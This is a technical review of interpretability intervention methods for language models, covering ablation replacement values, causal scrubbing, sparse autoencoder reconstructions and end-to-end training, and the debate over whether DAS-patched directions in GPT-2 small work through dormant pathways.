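Resampling seems to reproduce the model's mistakes best, but there are only two possible answers, so random guessing would reproduce half of them, and resampling's advantage may just come from added randomness. The omitted heads do seem to matter. When Zhang and colleagues restored 63 combinations of head and position, agreement on mistakes rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, with almost no loss elsewhere. A circuit can therefore score above 90% and still lack much of what determines the model's answers.

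*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a finding that depended on the type of ablation. Under resampling, circuits had a small advantage on the band of inputs from which they were extracted, and it was statistically significant in every model tested. The advantage was not significant in any model under mean ablation, and it disappeared under zero ablation.

Sometimes the replacement value makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed five heads from Llama-3.1-8B. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 40.6 with zeros as the replacement and 36.3 with means, compared with about 6 for five random heads. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied heads that let a model learn from examples to add one to every sum. When these heads were removed, the model always went back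 to ordinary addition, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or the heads' output on a matching ordinary sum. Zero ablation removes the heads' average output and mean ablation keeps it, so agreement between them suggests that the model mainly used the part of the output that varied from prompt to prompt.

### Choosing the constant by minimising loss

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a component's value can hurt a model's performance. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm caused by the new value's effect on later layers, which may process the input as if it were a different one or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

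Suppose a model has two possible inputs and a component that outputs +1 for the first and −1 for the second. Based on this output, the model assigns probability 1 to label A for the first input and to label B for the second, and both labels are correct. If a researcher inserts −1 while the model processes the first input, the model assigns probability 1 to the wrong label and its loss is infinite. If the researcher inserts 0 instead, and the later layers respond by giving each label even odds, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Both edits remove the component's information about the input, so the additional loss under −1 comes from spoofing.

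Optimal ablation looks for the constant that does the least damage:

a* = argmin_a E_x[ L(M(x; a), M(x)) ]

Here M(x) is the model's normal output, M(x; a) is its output with the component set to a, and L measures how far apart the two outputs are. Li and Janson find a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean. They use the training objective only to choose the replacement value and keep the model's weights frozen.

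Let g(a) be the average loss when the component is replaced with a constant a, and let a* be the constant that minimizes it. No replacement chosen independently of the input can have an average loss below g(a*). Zero ablation has a loss of g(0), and mean ablation has a loss of g at the component's mean. Resampling draws the value at random from other inputs, so its loss is an average of g over those draws, which cannot be lower than the minimum. All of these methods delete the component's information completely, so any loss above g(a*) must come from the replacement value. g(a*) may itself include some loss from spoofing, because every possible value might mislead the later layers a little.

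Li and Janson ablated each of the 156 attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Most of a typical component's apparent importance under the other three methods therefore came from spoofing. Optimal ablation also ranked the components much as counterfactual ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation.

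They also revisited factual recall, replacing the subject's initial vectors with a trained constant instead of noise. With noise, restoring attention in a window of five layers at the last position recovered at most 20.2% of the lost probability, and windows around layers 15 to 23 recovered 7.0% on average. With the constant, the maximum rose to 42.6% and the average for those middle windows fell to 1.7%, so noise had spread the measured effect over layers that probably contribute little.

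The best constant need not be a natural activation. In the example with two labels, the component never outputs 0, yet 0 is the best replacement because it leads the model to hedge. As with DAS, nothing in the loss penalizes a* for being far from natural activations. Li and Janson restrict the constant for an attention head to vectors that the head could write to the residual stream, but most of those vectors may never occur either.

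Li and Janson don't regard this as a defect. The components of a network determine one another so closely that almost any internal edit creates an impossible combination, and they think the useful question is whether the edit misleads the later computation. That standard is reasonable for measuring lost information, but the constant could still activate mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task. Li and Janson acknowledge this, but they think a model is unlikely to have many such mechanisms because spare ones waste capacity.

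GPT-2 small has at least one such spare, the Backup Name Movers, which copy names when the main Name Movers have been ablated. A small drop in performance after removing a Name Mover may therefore mean that the model can perform the task without it, even if the head contributes a lot in an ordinary run. This problem affects every kind of ablation, but a method that searches for the best remaining performance is especially likely to understate a head's normal role.

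Li and Janson checked whether trained constants could make arbitrary parts of the network perform the task. On IOI, random circuits had a loss of 2.723 with optimal ablation, compared with 0.176 for a circuit found by their search algorithm. So the constants cannot create the behaviour from any set of components. The test is weaker evidence about the circuits the search finds, because the search trains the constants and selects the connections together, and could favour a pathway that works only with those constants.

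The details of the training objective also matter. Li and Janson compare the ablated model's predictions with the original model's, including its mistakes. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, instead trains each constant to minimise the language-modelling loss on the task data, which rewards correct answers. It also trains each component's constant separately and reuses it during circuit discovery, although Li and Janson point out that the best constants depend on which other components are missing.

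The alternative is to train the model itself. With dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, a model can learn to treat zero as missing information. Li and Janson expect zero ablation to accurately measure the effect of deleting a component in such a model. They also expect the training to spread each computation over many redundant components, which would make the model harder to explain. Like mask training, dropout would also change the model under study.

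### Resampling to test a hypothesis

Spoofing distorts measurements of how much a model loses without a component, but it can be useful evidence when testing a claim that the component carries no relevant information. In the sports example, the model's answers followed the athlete in the other prompt, which shows that the ablated parts carry information about the sport.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) builds a general test on this idea. The hypothesis being tested is a diagram of the computation, which matches some parts of the network to its steps and treats the rest as irrelevant. Suppose the input is three numbers. Under the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first is above 3, component B does the same for the second, a later component D combines the two checks with "or", and the third number is irrelevant. If the hypothesis is correct, A's activation on (5, 6, 7)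 should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both.

The algorithm works backwards from the output. At each component that is important under the hypothesis, it picks a random input that gives the same value for the corresponding step of the hypothesis, then does the same for the components that feed into it. Components that are irrelevant under the hypothesis get their activations from unrelated random inputs. One run can combine activations from dozens of inputs, a mixture that no single input would produce. If the hypothesis is right, performance should stay about the same.

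Redwood Research prefers resampling activations over replacing them with zeros or means, because resampling keeps each activation in its usual range and breaks only its link to the current input. The claim being tested is that this link doesn't matter, which can be true even if the model would fail without the component's average output.

Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. On their scale, 100% is the original model's loss and 0% is the loss after shuffling the labels. Two partial versions of the hypothesis scored 88% and 84%, and the full version scored 72%. In a second model, they studied induction heads, which continue repeated text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting what followed it. The standard account of these heads recovered only 35% of performance. After they added more routes for the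 information to that account, the figure rose to 86%.

A low score is evidence that the hypothesis omits something the behaviour depends on, at least on the dataset used. The missing part may be uninteresting, such as information about sentence structure, but the hypothesis treats it as irrelevant. Unnatural mixtures do not invalidate this conclusion, because the hypothesis implies that they would not change the behaviour.

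A high score establishes less, because the test cannot distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data. A hypothesis that omits a harmful component can also score too high, since resampling may remove the harm and offset a loss elsewhere. Intermediate scores are hard to interpret too, and one of the researchers behind the method later commented that they regretted having thought they knew how to interpret its numbers.

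## Sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and what they are trained to preserve

Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to replace an activation with an approximate copy made of parts that people can interpret. The copy is supposed to keep the activation's information, whereas researchers choose ablation values to remove it.

SAEs are a response to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a direction in activation space that stands for something, such as a topic or a kind of word. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them. In the version that Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, use, an encoder turns the activation a into feature strengths f, and a decoder turns those back into a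 reconstruction â:

f = ReLU(W a + b)

â = Dᵀ f + c

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so a feature is either off or has a positive strength. Each row of D is one feature's direction. Each GPT-2 small activation is a vector of 768 numbers. Braun and colleagues used a dictionary of 46,080 features for these activations, and a few dozen features are active on a typical token.

The standard training loss is the squared error plus sparsity penalty given earlier, with φ as the penalty's weight:

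L_local = ‖a − â‖² + φ‖f‖₁

TopK SAEs keep only the k strongest features, so they need no sparsity penalty. Neither their loss nor the standard SAE loss, which adds a sparsity penalty to the reconstruction error, depends on what the network later does with the activation.

### Running the model on a reconstruction

Reading off the features doesn't change the model's computation, but replacing a with â and running the later layers on it is an intervention. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) calls the result an "SAE-based proxy" for the model. Researchers run this proxy to evaluate an SAE, by measuring how much worse the model predicts text, and often to edit features. Suppose someone sets a "Rome" feature to zero, decodes the rest, and finds that the model no longer completes the Colosseum sentence with "Rome". The edited state lacks both the feature and everything the SAE failed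 to reconstruct, so either loss could explain the change.

That second loss can be large. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, cite an earlier finding that GPT-4 with reconstructions inserted predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Errors also compound across layers. They measured a loss of 3.55 in Llama-3.1-8B with three SAEs inserted and 7.83 with seven.

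Researchers can avoid this problem by adding the part the reconstruction misses, a − â, back after the edit. If the edit changes the strength of one feature by δ, the final state is a + δd, where d is that feature's direction. This is ordinary steering, and *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) steers with SAE features this way, without inserting a reconstruction. But when researchers want to explain a whole computation in terms of features, a − â becomes an extra component that nobody can interpret. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) reports that this component is often among the most important contributors to the output.

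Adding sensible features together does not necessarily produce a natural activation. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built artificial activations from SAE features. Matching the statistics and geometry of real feature combinations made them more realistic, but they still lacked the plateau around real activations, where small changes hardly affect the output. Grant and colleagues found that SAE reconstructions of real activations in Llama-3-8B can also diverge from natural ones.

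### Reconstruction errors and random errors

An SAE with a small squared error might be expected to change the model's output only a little. Gurnee's *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (March 2024) tested this in GPT-2 small on two million tokens. For each activation a, Gurnee picked a random point as far from a as the reconstruction â was, then ran the model from â and from the random point. Gurnee measured the damage as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and new next-token probabilities, which is zero when they are identical.

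Although the two errors were equally long, the SAE's changed the model's output far more, with an average KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times that of the random error across the layers of the residual stream. Giving the original activation the SAE reconstruction's length had almost no effect, so the SAE's tendency to produce slightly short vectors doesn't explain the gap. When Gurnee replaced the state at a single token, the SAE's divergence at that token was still more than twice the random one, so the gap doesn't depend on errors accumulating over many tokens. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was smaller, between 0.9 and 1.7. Many individual reconstructions were no worse than a typical random point, but others were very bad.

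Gurnee offered several explanations, including that the SAE may be unable to represent some features sparsely and that the random baseline may have been unfair. For example, if activations occupy only 500 of 1,000 dimensions and the model ignores the other 500, then on average half of a random error's squared length falls in the dimensions that the model ignores. The SAE's error stays mostly in the dimensions that the model uses, so it does more damage at the same length, even though the random error produces a less natural activation.

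The baseline seems to account for much of the gap. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced Gurnee's result and then tried errors in more realistic directions. They took the difference between two real activations from elsewhere in the data, or between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and scaled it to the length of the SAE's error. These errors generally did about as much damage as the SAE's. At layer 6 the match was close for SAEs of every sparsity they tried, though at other layers it varied considerably. They conclude that SAE errors are no longer "pathologically high" against a proper baseline.

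This correction explains the puzzling result, but the reconstruction still changes the model's predictions. Squared error is a poor measure of how much they change, because errors of the same length can have very different effects.

The errors are also systematic. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length, and that larger SAEs mostly have high error in the same contexts as smaller ones. Part of the error may come from a single dominant direction that models use to mark "attention sinks", which are tokens that draw attention regardless of their meaning. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) removed this direction from the activation before applying the SAE and added the original value back afterwards. The SAE's error on the rest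 of the activation fell in every model, by 0.8 to 33.9%.

### Training on the output

Squared error weights every direction equally, but the later layers may depend on some directions more than others. Suppose a state has two numbers and the later layers use only the sign of the second, so that the model outputs "Rome" if it is positive and "Paris" if it is negative. If the state is (8, 1), the reconstruction (8, −1) has a squared error of 4 but changes the output to "Paris", while the reconstruction (3, 1) has a squared error of 25 and keeps the output as "Rome".

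Braun and colleagues found a real case of this at layer 10 of GPT-2 small. One direction has very large values at the first token, and its values at other tokens have little effect on the output. A standard SAE reproduced that direction accurately at every token. They mapped this SAE's features together with those of an SAE trained to preserve the model's output. One region of the map contained 593 features from the standard SAE, all related to that direction, and only 2 from the other SAE.

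Their end-to-end SAE drops the squared error. They insert â, run the frozen later layers to get the output ŷ, and compare it with the original output y:

L_e2e = KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖f‖₁

Braun and colleagues saw a risk in this. Training might find a hidden pathway, so that the later layers reach the same output from â by a computation they don't normally perform. They therefore trained a third kind of SAE with an additional term for the later layers:

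L_e2e+ds = KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖f‖₁ + β/(L − l) · Σₖ ‖â⁽ᵏ⁾ − a⁽ᵏ⁾‖²

The SAE sits at layer l of a network with L layers. For each later layer k, up to L − 1, the sum compares the activation when the SAE is inserted, â⁽ᵏ⁾, to the original activation, a⁽ᵏ⁾. The term does not include the SAE's own layer, so it does not penalize the SAE for dropping information that the later layers don't use.

The following SAEs for layer 6 damage the model's predictions by similar amounts. The unedited model has a loss of 3.139.

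| Training loss | Active features per token | Features in use over the dataset | Increase in the model's loss | Length of â relative to a, after the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 | 0.92 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 | 0.31 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 | 0.56 |

SAEs trained with either kind of output training needed about half as many active features as the local SAE, or fewer. With the same number of active features, they caused less than 45% of the local SAE's increase in loss. They took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train. In an automated test, the third SAE's features were at least as interpretable as the local SAE's.

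The last column shows how far the end-to-end SAE moves the state to achieve this. Its reconstructions are on average less than a third as long as the originals. This barely harms the output because GPT-2 normalises the length of the residual stream before each layer reads it. But the later layers still add outputs of roughly their usual size to this shorter stream, so those outputs are about three times as large as usual relative to the stream they are added to. The reconstructions also point in less accurate directions than the local SAE's.

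At every later layer, the end-to-end SAE left activations much further from the originals than the local SAE did, even though the two damaged the output equally. When the training loss included the later-layer term, these errors were almost the same as the local SAE's. The residual stream carries any error at layer 6 forward unless a later layer cancels it, so the term also limits the error in the layer 6 reconstruction, which may be why the reconstructed vectors shrink less.

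The term also made the features more reproducible. Two end-to-end SAEs trained from different random seeds learned quite different features, while the other two kinds learned similar ones each time. Braun and colleagues infer that many sets of features can produce the same output by different routes. A feature from a purely end-to-end SAE is therefore weak evidence about how the unedited model computes its answer. (Good reconstructions don't guarantee the same features either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs trained on different amounts of data can behave alike without recovering the same features.)

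Lee and Heimersheim tested these SAEs by varying the length of each reconstruction error while keeping its direction. Errors from local SAEs behaved like the realistic baseline at all lengths. Errors from both kinds of output-trained SAE had little effect up to a length of about 50, after which the effect grew rapidly. Two real activations at this layer are about 82 apart. Output training had apparently put the errors in directions that have little effect on later layers, but only while the errors are short. An SAE that passes the output test may therefore fail when a researcher edits its features and pushes the activation further. The individual features of output-trained SAEs also didn't affect the output more strongly than those of ordinary SAEs, which is surprising because output training is meant to find the features that matter most.

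### Combining the two losses

Later work mostly keeps squared error and adds output training at the end. Karvonen trains an SAE on squared error as usual, then switches for the last 25 million tokens to

L = ½ (‖a − â‖² + α · KL)

where α adjusts itself so that the two terms have equal size. This reduced the damage to the model's predictions by 20 to 50%, about as much as full end-to-end training for less computation. *Gemma Scope 2*, a large set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), includes a few fine-tuned with a version of this loss in which the user sets the balance.

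Unlike the later-layer term, the squared error here applies at the SAE's own layer, so it directly discourages unnatural states. When Karvonen fine-tuned on KL alone, the model's predictions were virtually as good as with the combined loss, but the reconstructions were significantly further from the original activations. An evaluation based only on the output would not have shown this difference.

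It is less clear whether the combined loss finds better features. On SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, fine-tuning improved some scores and lowered others, depending on the type of SAE. Fully end-to-end SAEs did notably worse on several tests despite predicting text about as well. One of these tests, RAVEL, checks whether editing features can change a model's answer about where a city is without changing its answer about which language people speak there. Karvonen suggests that end-to-end training may work less well because it uses consecutive, correlated tokens, but also that its features may be more faithful to the model and harder to detect with current tests.

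*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a loss term meant to preserve the information that simple readouts, such as linear probes, can extract. The term keeps a readout's results similar whether it is fitted to the reconstructions or to the original activations. The mathematical guarantee covers readouts fitted separately to each, which can adjust if the reconstruction is rotated or rescaled. The model's own later layers have fixed weights and can't adjust, so the guarantee doesn't imply that they can use the reconstruction.

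Chen and colleagues leave the SAE unchanged and train small additions to the model's weights so that its output with the SAE inserted matches the original output. For single SAEs, this closed 30 to 55% of the gap in loss between the model with the SAE inserted and the original model. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, the loss fell from 7.83 to 2.78. As with mask training, the unusual input becomes ordinary for the new model, but a circuit found in that model may depend on adjustments that the original never had.

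### Replacements that compensate for each other

When researchers replace several parts of a network at once, training the replacements to match the network's output can teach them to correct each other's mistakes. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, demonstrated this with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. They replaced all four MLPs of a small language model with transcoders trained to match the model's final output. In one version, each transcoder received the input that its MLP would have had in the original model. In the other, it received the input as altered by the earlier transcoders. A transcoder that had learned what its MLP does should work in both versions.

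The best transcoders trained on clean inputs, which are the natural ones, raised the model's loss by only 0.18 on those inputs. When errors passed between layers, transcoders trained on clean inputs raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained with errors from earlier layers raised it by as little as 0.32 in that setting, but by 1.6 to 2.2 on clean inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors rather than simply learning the MLPs' computations. Training each transcoder separately on the output made them more robust, but inserting all four together still raised the loss by 0.56 to 0.99.

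Bushnaq and colleagues also train on the output, but under many interventions instead of one. Their method splits the model's weight matrices into simple pieces that sum to the originals. It estimates which pieces are necessary for each input, then trains the pieces so that removing any combination of the others barely changes the output, even when the combination is chosen to do the most damage. A decomposition that relied on one pattern of errors would tend to fail this training. In the settings used to test the transcoders, the method raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42. The best transcoders did better than this in the setting they were trained for, but far worse in the wrong one. The method's protection against harmful interventions is still limited. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 when an adversary had 20 steps to search for a harmful combination of supposedly unnecessary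 pieces, and 25.3 when it had 160 steps.

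## A patched direction that works through a dormant pathway

DAS rewards only the final output, as the transcoders' training did, so a direction that switches on a hidden pathway can earn the same reward as one that carries a variable the network uses. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed how such a direction can arise, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

A patch along a direction v changes the output only under two conditions. The base and source states must differ along v, and the later computation must respond to changes along v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda point out that v can meet these conditions by combining two unrelated directions:

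- A disconnected direction varies with the input, but the output does not depend on it. Any change along it lies in the behavioural null-space.
- A dormant direction has roughly the same value on all the inputs being compared, but the output would change if it took some other value.

Patching along the disconnected direction alone does nothing because the output doesn't depend on it, and patching along the dormant direction alone does nothing because the base and source states don't differ along it. But patching along their sum, v, changes the output. The two states differ along v because of its disconnected part, and the patch moves the base state by that difference along all of v, including the dormant part, which affects the output.

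### A network with three hidden units

Their toy network takes a number x, writes it to three hidden units as x · (1, 0, 1), and reads them with the weights (0, 2, 1). The hidden state is therefore (x, 0, x) and the output is 2 · 0 + x = x. The first unit is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries x to the output.

Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5, with hidden states (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). To patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, we find the difference between the two states along v, which is 4/√2, and multiply it by v to get (2, 2, 0). Adding this to the base state gives the edited state (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. For any base x and source x′, the edited state is ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x) and the output is x′.

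Copying the third unit from the source also gives x′, by replacing the old value. The patch along v instead leaves the old value in place and adds the difference between the inputs through the dormant unit. That unit receives half the difference, and its output weight of 2 doubles it.

| Direction patched | Edited state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First unit, (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit, (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
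| Third unit, (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Sum of the first two, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Direction of natural change, (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The outputs alone don't distinguish the last three patches. Divergence from natural states doesn't identify the dormant pathway either. Every natural state has equal first and third values, so no input produces (1, 0, 5) or (3, 2, 1). Of these two, only (3, 2, 1) has a nonzero value in the second unit, which is zero on every input.

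Tanyel and Ayvaz describe a two-dimensional version with no working pathway. The input changes the state only along the first dimension, and the output depends only on the second. Copying the whole state from one input to another doesn't change the output, but patching only along the diagonal changes it by half the difference between the two states. Makelov, Lange and Nanda found something similar in GPT-2 small.

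### An MLP between two groups of heads

In the IOI circuit, the S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 influence the later Name Movers by signalling whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. The layer 8 MLP is between the two groups, but it contributed little according to the original circuit analysis.

The experiment uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the order of the names. Suppose the base is "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", and the source begins "Then, John and Mary" instead. The right answer to both is "Mary". But the signal from the source run steers the Name Movers away from the first name, which is Mary in the base, so a successful patch should make the model answer "John".

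Makelov, Lange and Nanda trained one DAS direction on the MLP's 3,072 hidden neurons and another on the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They tested both directions on names, objects, places and a sentence template that did not appear in training. They mainly measured the percentage by which a patch lowers the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". At 100%, the average preference for "Mary" is gone, and above 100% it has reversed.

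| What the patch copies | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part only | 13.9% | 0.4% |

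Copying everything in the MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name, but copying one direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. The average logit difference was about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1, so a reduction of that size would leave odds of about 6 to 1. The learned residual direction also has a larger effect than the whole vector it belongs to. This can happen for more general reasons, so it isn't enough to show that a direction works through a dormant pathway.

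### Removing the disconnected part

The MLP's neurons affect the rest of the network only through a matrix, W, that turns 3,072 numbers into 768. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space, or three quarters, therefore have no effect on the output. This makes it possible to split the learned direction exactly:

v = v_null + v_row

W maps v_null to zero, and v_row is the rest of the patched direction. The diagnostic discards v_null, rescales v_row to length one, and patches along it. If v_row is dormant, the patch should copy little. In the MLP, the effect dropped from 46.7% to 13.5%, so v_row was mostly but not completely dormant. The two parts had similar lengths (0.65 and 0.75). The theory predicts this because an equal mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction gives the strongest effect.

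Every direction in the residual stream is read by some later component, so Makelov, Lange and Nanda instead counted a direction as connected if the three main Name Movers could read it through their query matrices, which cover 192 of the 768 dimensions. Other components can still read the "disconnected" part, which is why it had an effect of 13.9%. Removing it left 127.5%, close to the effect of the whole vector. They found that only the S-Inhibition heads had output along this direction that depended on the order of the names, as the known circuit would predict.

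Other checks on the MLP direction agreed with the diagnostic. The activations for the two name orders were much further apart along v_null than along v_row. In unedited runs, the MLP wrote little to the residual direction that the Name Movers are most sensitive to, but after the patch it wrote a lot.

They then repeated the search with 100 dimensions instead of one. Patching the learned MLP subspace lowered the logit difference by 62%. This time they kept the disconnected parts but patched them separately from the connected parts, so that a difference in one could no longer change the other, and the effect fell to 17%. For a 100-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, the same procedure changed the effect only from 190% to 200%.

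The most telling check used an MLP with random weights. DAS found a direction in its neurons, and the researchers added the change in output from patching that direction to the real MLP's output. This lowered the logit difference more than the original direction did. The effect therefore doesn't require anything that layer 8 learned about names. It seems to require only that the MLP lies between components that pass a signal through the residual stream. The MLP's neurons vary with that signal because the MLP receives it, and W can write in any residual direction, including the one the later heads read.

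Makelov, Lange and Nanda expect the same problem in many MLPs that lie between two communicating components. They recommend searching in the residual stream instead, since every contribution to a position passes through it. They also recommend checking how a direction works as well as what it does to the output.

Changing the training objective might also help. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides the state into subspaces that depend on one another as little as possible, without rewarding the effect of a patch. It argues that this objective would reject the split behind the dormant pathway because the two sides share a lot of information. This is correct in the toy network, but the objective would reject the third unit for the same reason, since the first unit holds a copy of x. It would favour (1, 0, 1)/√2, the direction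 of natural change. The argument is plausible, but the paper does not test it on the MLP where the problem appeared.

### Editing facts in layers that may not store them

The same thing happened with factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Makelov, Lange and Nanda trained a separate MLP direction for each of 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Patching along these directions often changed the model's answer to that of the source fact. Copying the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect, and so did patching only the connected part of the direction.

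This matters for methods that edit facts permanently. ROME, one such method, changes an MLP's output matrix from W to W + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. For any patch along v, there is an edit of this form that gives the same MLP output on the base prompt:

a = [v · (h_source − h_base)] Wv, with b chosen so that b · h_base = 1

The edited matrix then adds exactly a to the MLP's output, as the patch would have. Unlike the patch, the edit applies at every token, but in their tests this made almost no difference to the answers.

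An edit can therefore succeed by using a dormant pathway in a layer that does not store the fact. This would explain why Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that ROME worked even in layers where the fact did not appear to be stored. Makelov, Lange and Nanda object to treating an edit's success as evidence of where the fact was stored, but not to the edit itself, since its purpose is to change the model.

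### The reply

Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion". One of them, Atticus Geiger, also co-wrote the 2024 conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Their central argument is that a network's activations vary with its inputs, and this variation need not avoid directions that the next matrix ignores. When three quarters of the dimensions are disconnected, an ordinary distributed code will probably extend into them. They therefore consider a large disconnected part normal and no reason to distrust a representation.

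They also argue that the dormant pathway may be evidence of latent causal structure. In the toy network, one can choose new axes for the hidden units so that their contributions to the output are x, −x and x, which still sum to x. On this view, the network copies its input in two ways, and a third contribution normally cancels one of the copies. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 replaces only the first x, giving x′ − x + x = x′. Nothing in the network's behaviour shows that the original axes are the right ones. Makelov, Lange and Nanda make the same point about their example, with slightly different axes.

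Wu and colleagues then apply the diagnostic to the toy network's third unit, which everyone would agree is a correct answer. The unit's connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). With base 1 and source 5, they calculate that patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The patch keeps only 20% of its effect, so the diagnostic makes the true unit look like an illusion.

That figure depends on the vector's length, which is about 0.45. A patch along a direction requires a vector of length one, so Makelov, Lange and Nanda rescale the vector to that length. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling makes the loss larger, but in this example it removes the loss. The edited state becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. In general, a direction that points exactly along the change between base and source passes the rescaled test no matter how much of it is disconnected. The diagnostic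 is therefore less likely to reject distributed codes than the reply suggests, although a good direction at some other angle could still fail.

A different problem with the corrected calculation is that the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 passes the rescaled test too. The network has a single output, so the connected part of both directions lies along (0, 2, 1). The diagnostic can detect the dormant pathway only if we treat the first two units as a separate component, like the MLP in GPT-2 small. The connected part is then the second unit alone, and patching it has no effect.

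### Disputes about facts and about the word

The two groups agree on the main measurements. Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search and got an IIA of about 70% for the residual stream and 4% for the MLP, close to the original 74.8% and 4.2%. They read the 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also criticise the percentage fall in logit difference as a measure, because it can be large when the probabilities barely change. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%.

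That example starts from a model with almost no preference, whereas GPT-2 small has a strong one on this task. Several components of the IOI circuit contribute to the answer, so one of them can matter without flipping it alone. Still, a researcher who required a high IIA would have discarded the MLP direction, and to that extent the reply is right that the direction need not have misled researchers. Requiring a high IIA would have helped less in the factual recall experiment, where the patches often changed the answer.

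Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to that experiment. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may have learned only to produce one particular answer. They predict that it would fail on other facts, which further tests could settle. This kind of overfitting cannot explain the IOI result, because the test prompts there had new names and a new template.

Whether the layer 8 MLP contains two real contributions that cancel is harder to settle. Researchers have found attention heads that partly cancel each other, so the idea is not absurd. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda think strong contributions that cancel almost exactly are unlikely to be common, and their experiment shows that such pairs can exist in an MLP with random weights, where any latent causal structure could not have come from training.

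The rest of the dispute is about which parts of a network count as units and what "illusion" means. If we can mix the MLP's neurons freely with the residual stream, the learned direction can look like the one that really carries the signal, as it does in the toy network with new axes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda keep the neurons and the residual stream separate because attention heads and MLPs seem to do different kinds of work. *Parasite Features* (2026) treats their example as a special case of a wider class, in which the two directions need not be perpendicular, and reports that Grant and colleagues see it as a case of divergent states. Under either classification, whether "illusion" is a fair word depends on the claim. Patching the MLP direction can change the model's answer, so a claim limited to that effect is correct. The word fits a claim that GPT-2 small normally sends the order of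 the names through that MLP, since copying the whole layer does not move the answer towards the other name.

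## How far common interventions move a state, and when that does harm

An edit can produce unnatural states even without the particular arrangement of directions that a dormant pathway requires. Grant and colleagues (ICLR 2026) showed that common interventions regularly produce such states, then tried to work out when this undermines a conclusion and when it is harmless.

### Why swapping coordinates creates new states

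Suppose the natural states of one class fill a disc with centre c and radius r. Let the source state be c + u and the base state c + v, where u and v are at most r long. A patch that takes the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base gives

ĥ = c + (u₁, v₂), at a distance of √(u₁² + v₂²) from the centre.

If the source is at the far right of the disc, u = (r, 0), and the base is at the top, v = (0, r), then the edited state is c + (r, r). Its distance from the centre is √(r² + r²) = √2 · r, about 41% beyond the edge. No pair can put the edited state farther out, because neither coordinate can exceed r. Many other pairs also put it outside the disc. If the source and base lie on the edge at random angles a and b, the squared distance is r²(cos²a + sin²b), which exceeds r² whenever sin²b is larger than sin²a. This happens half the time.

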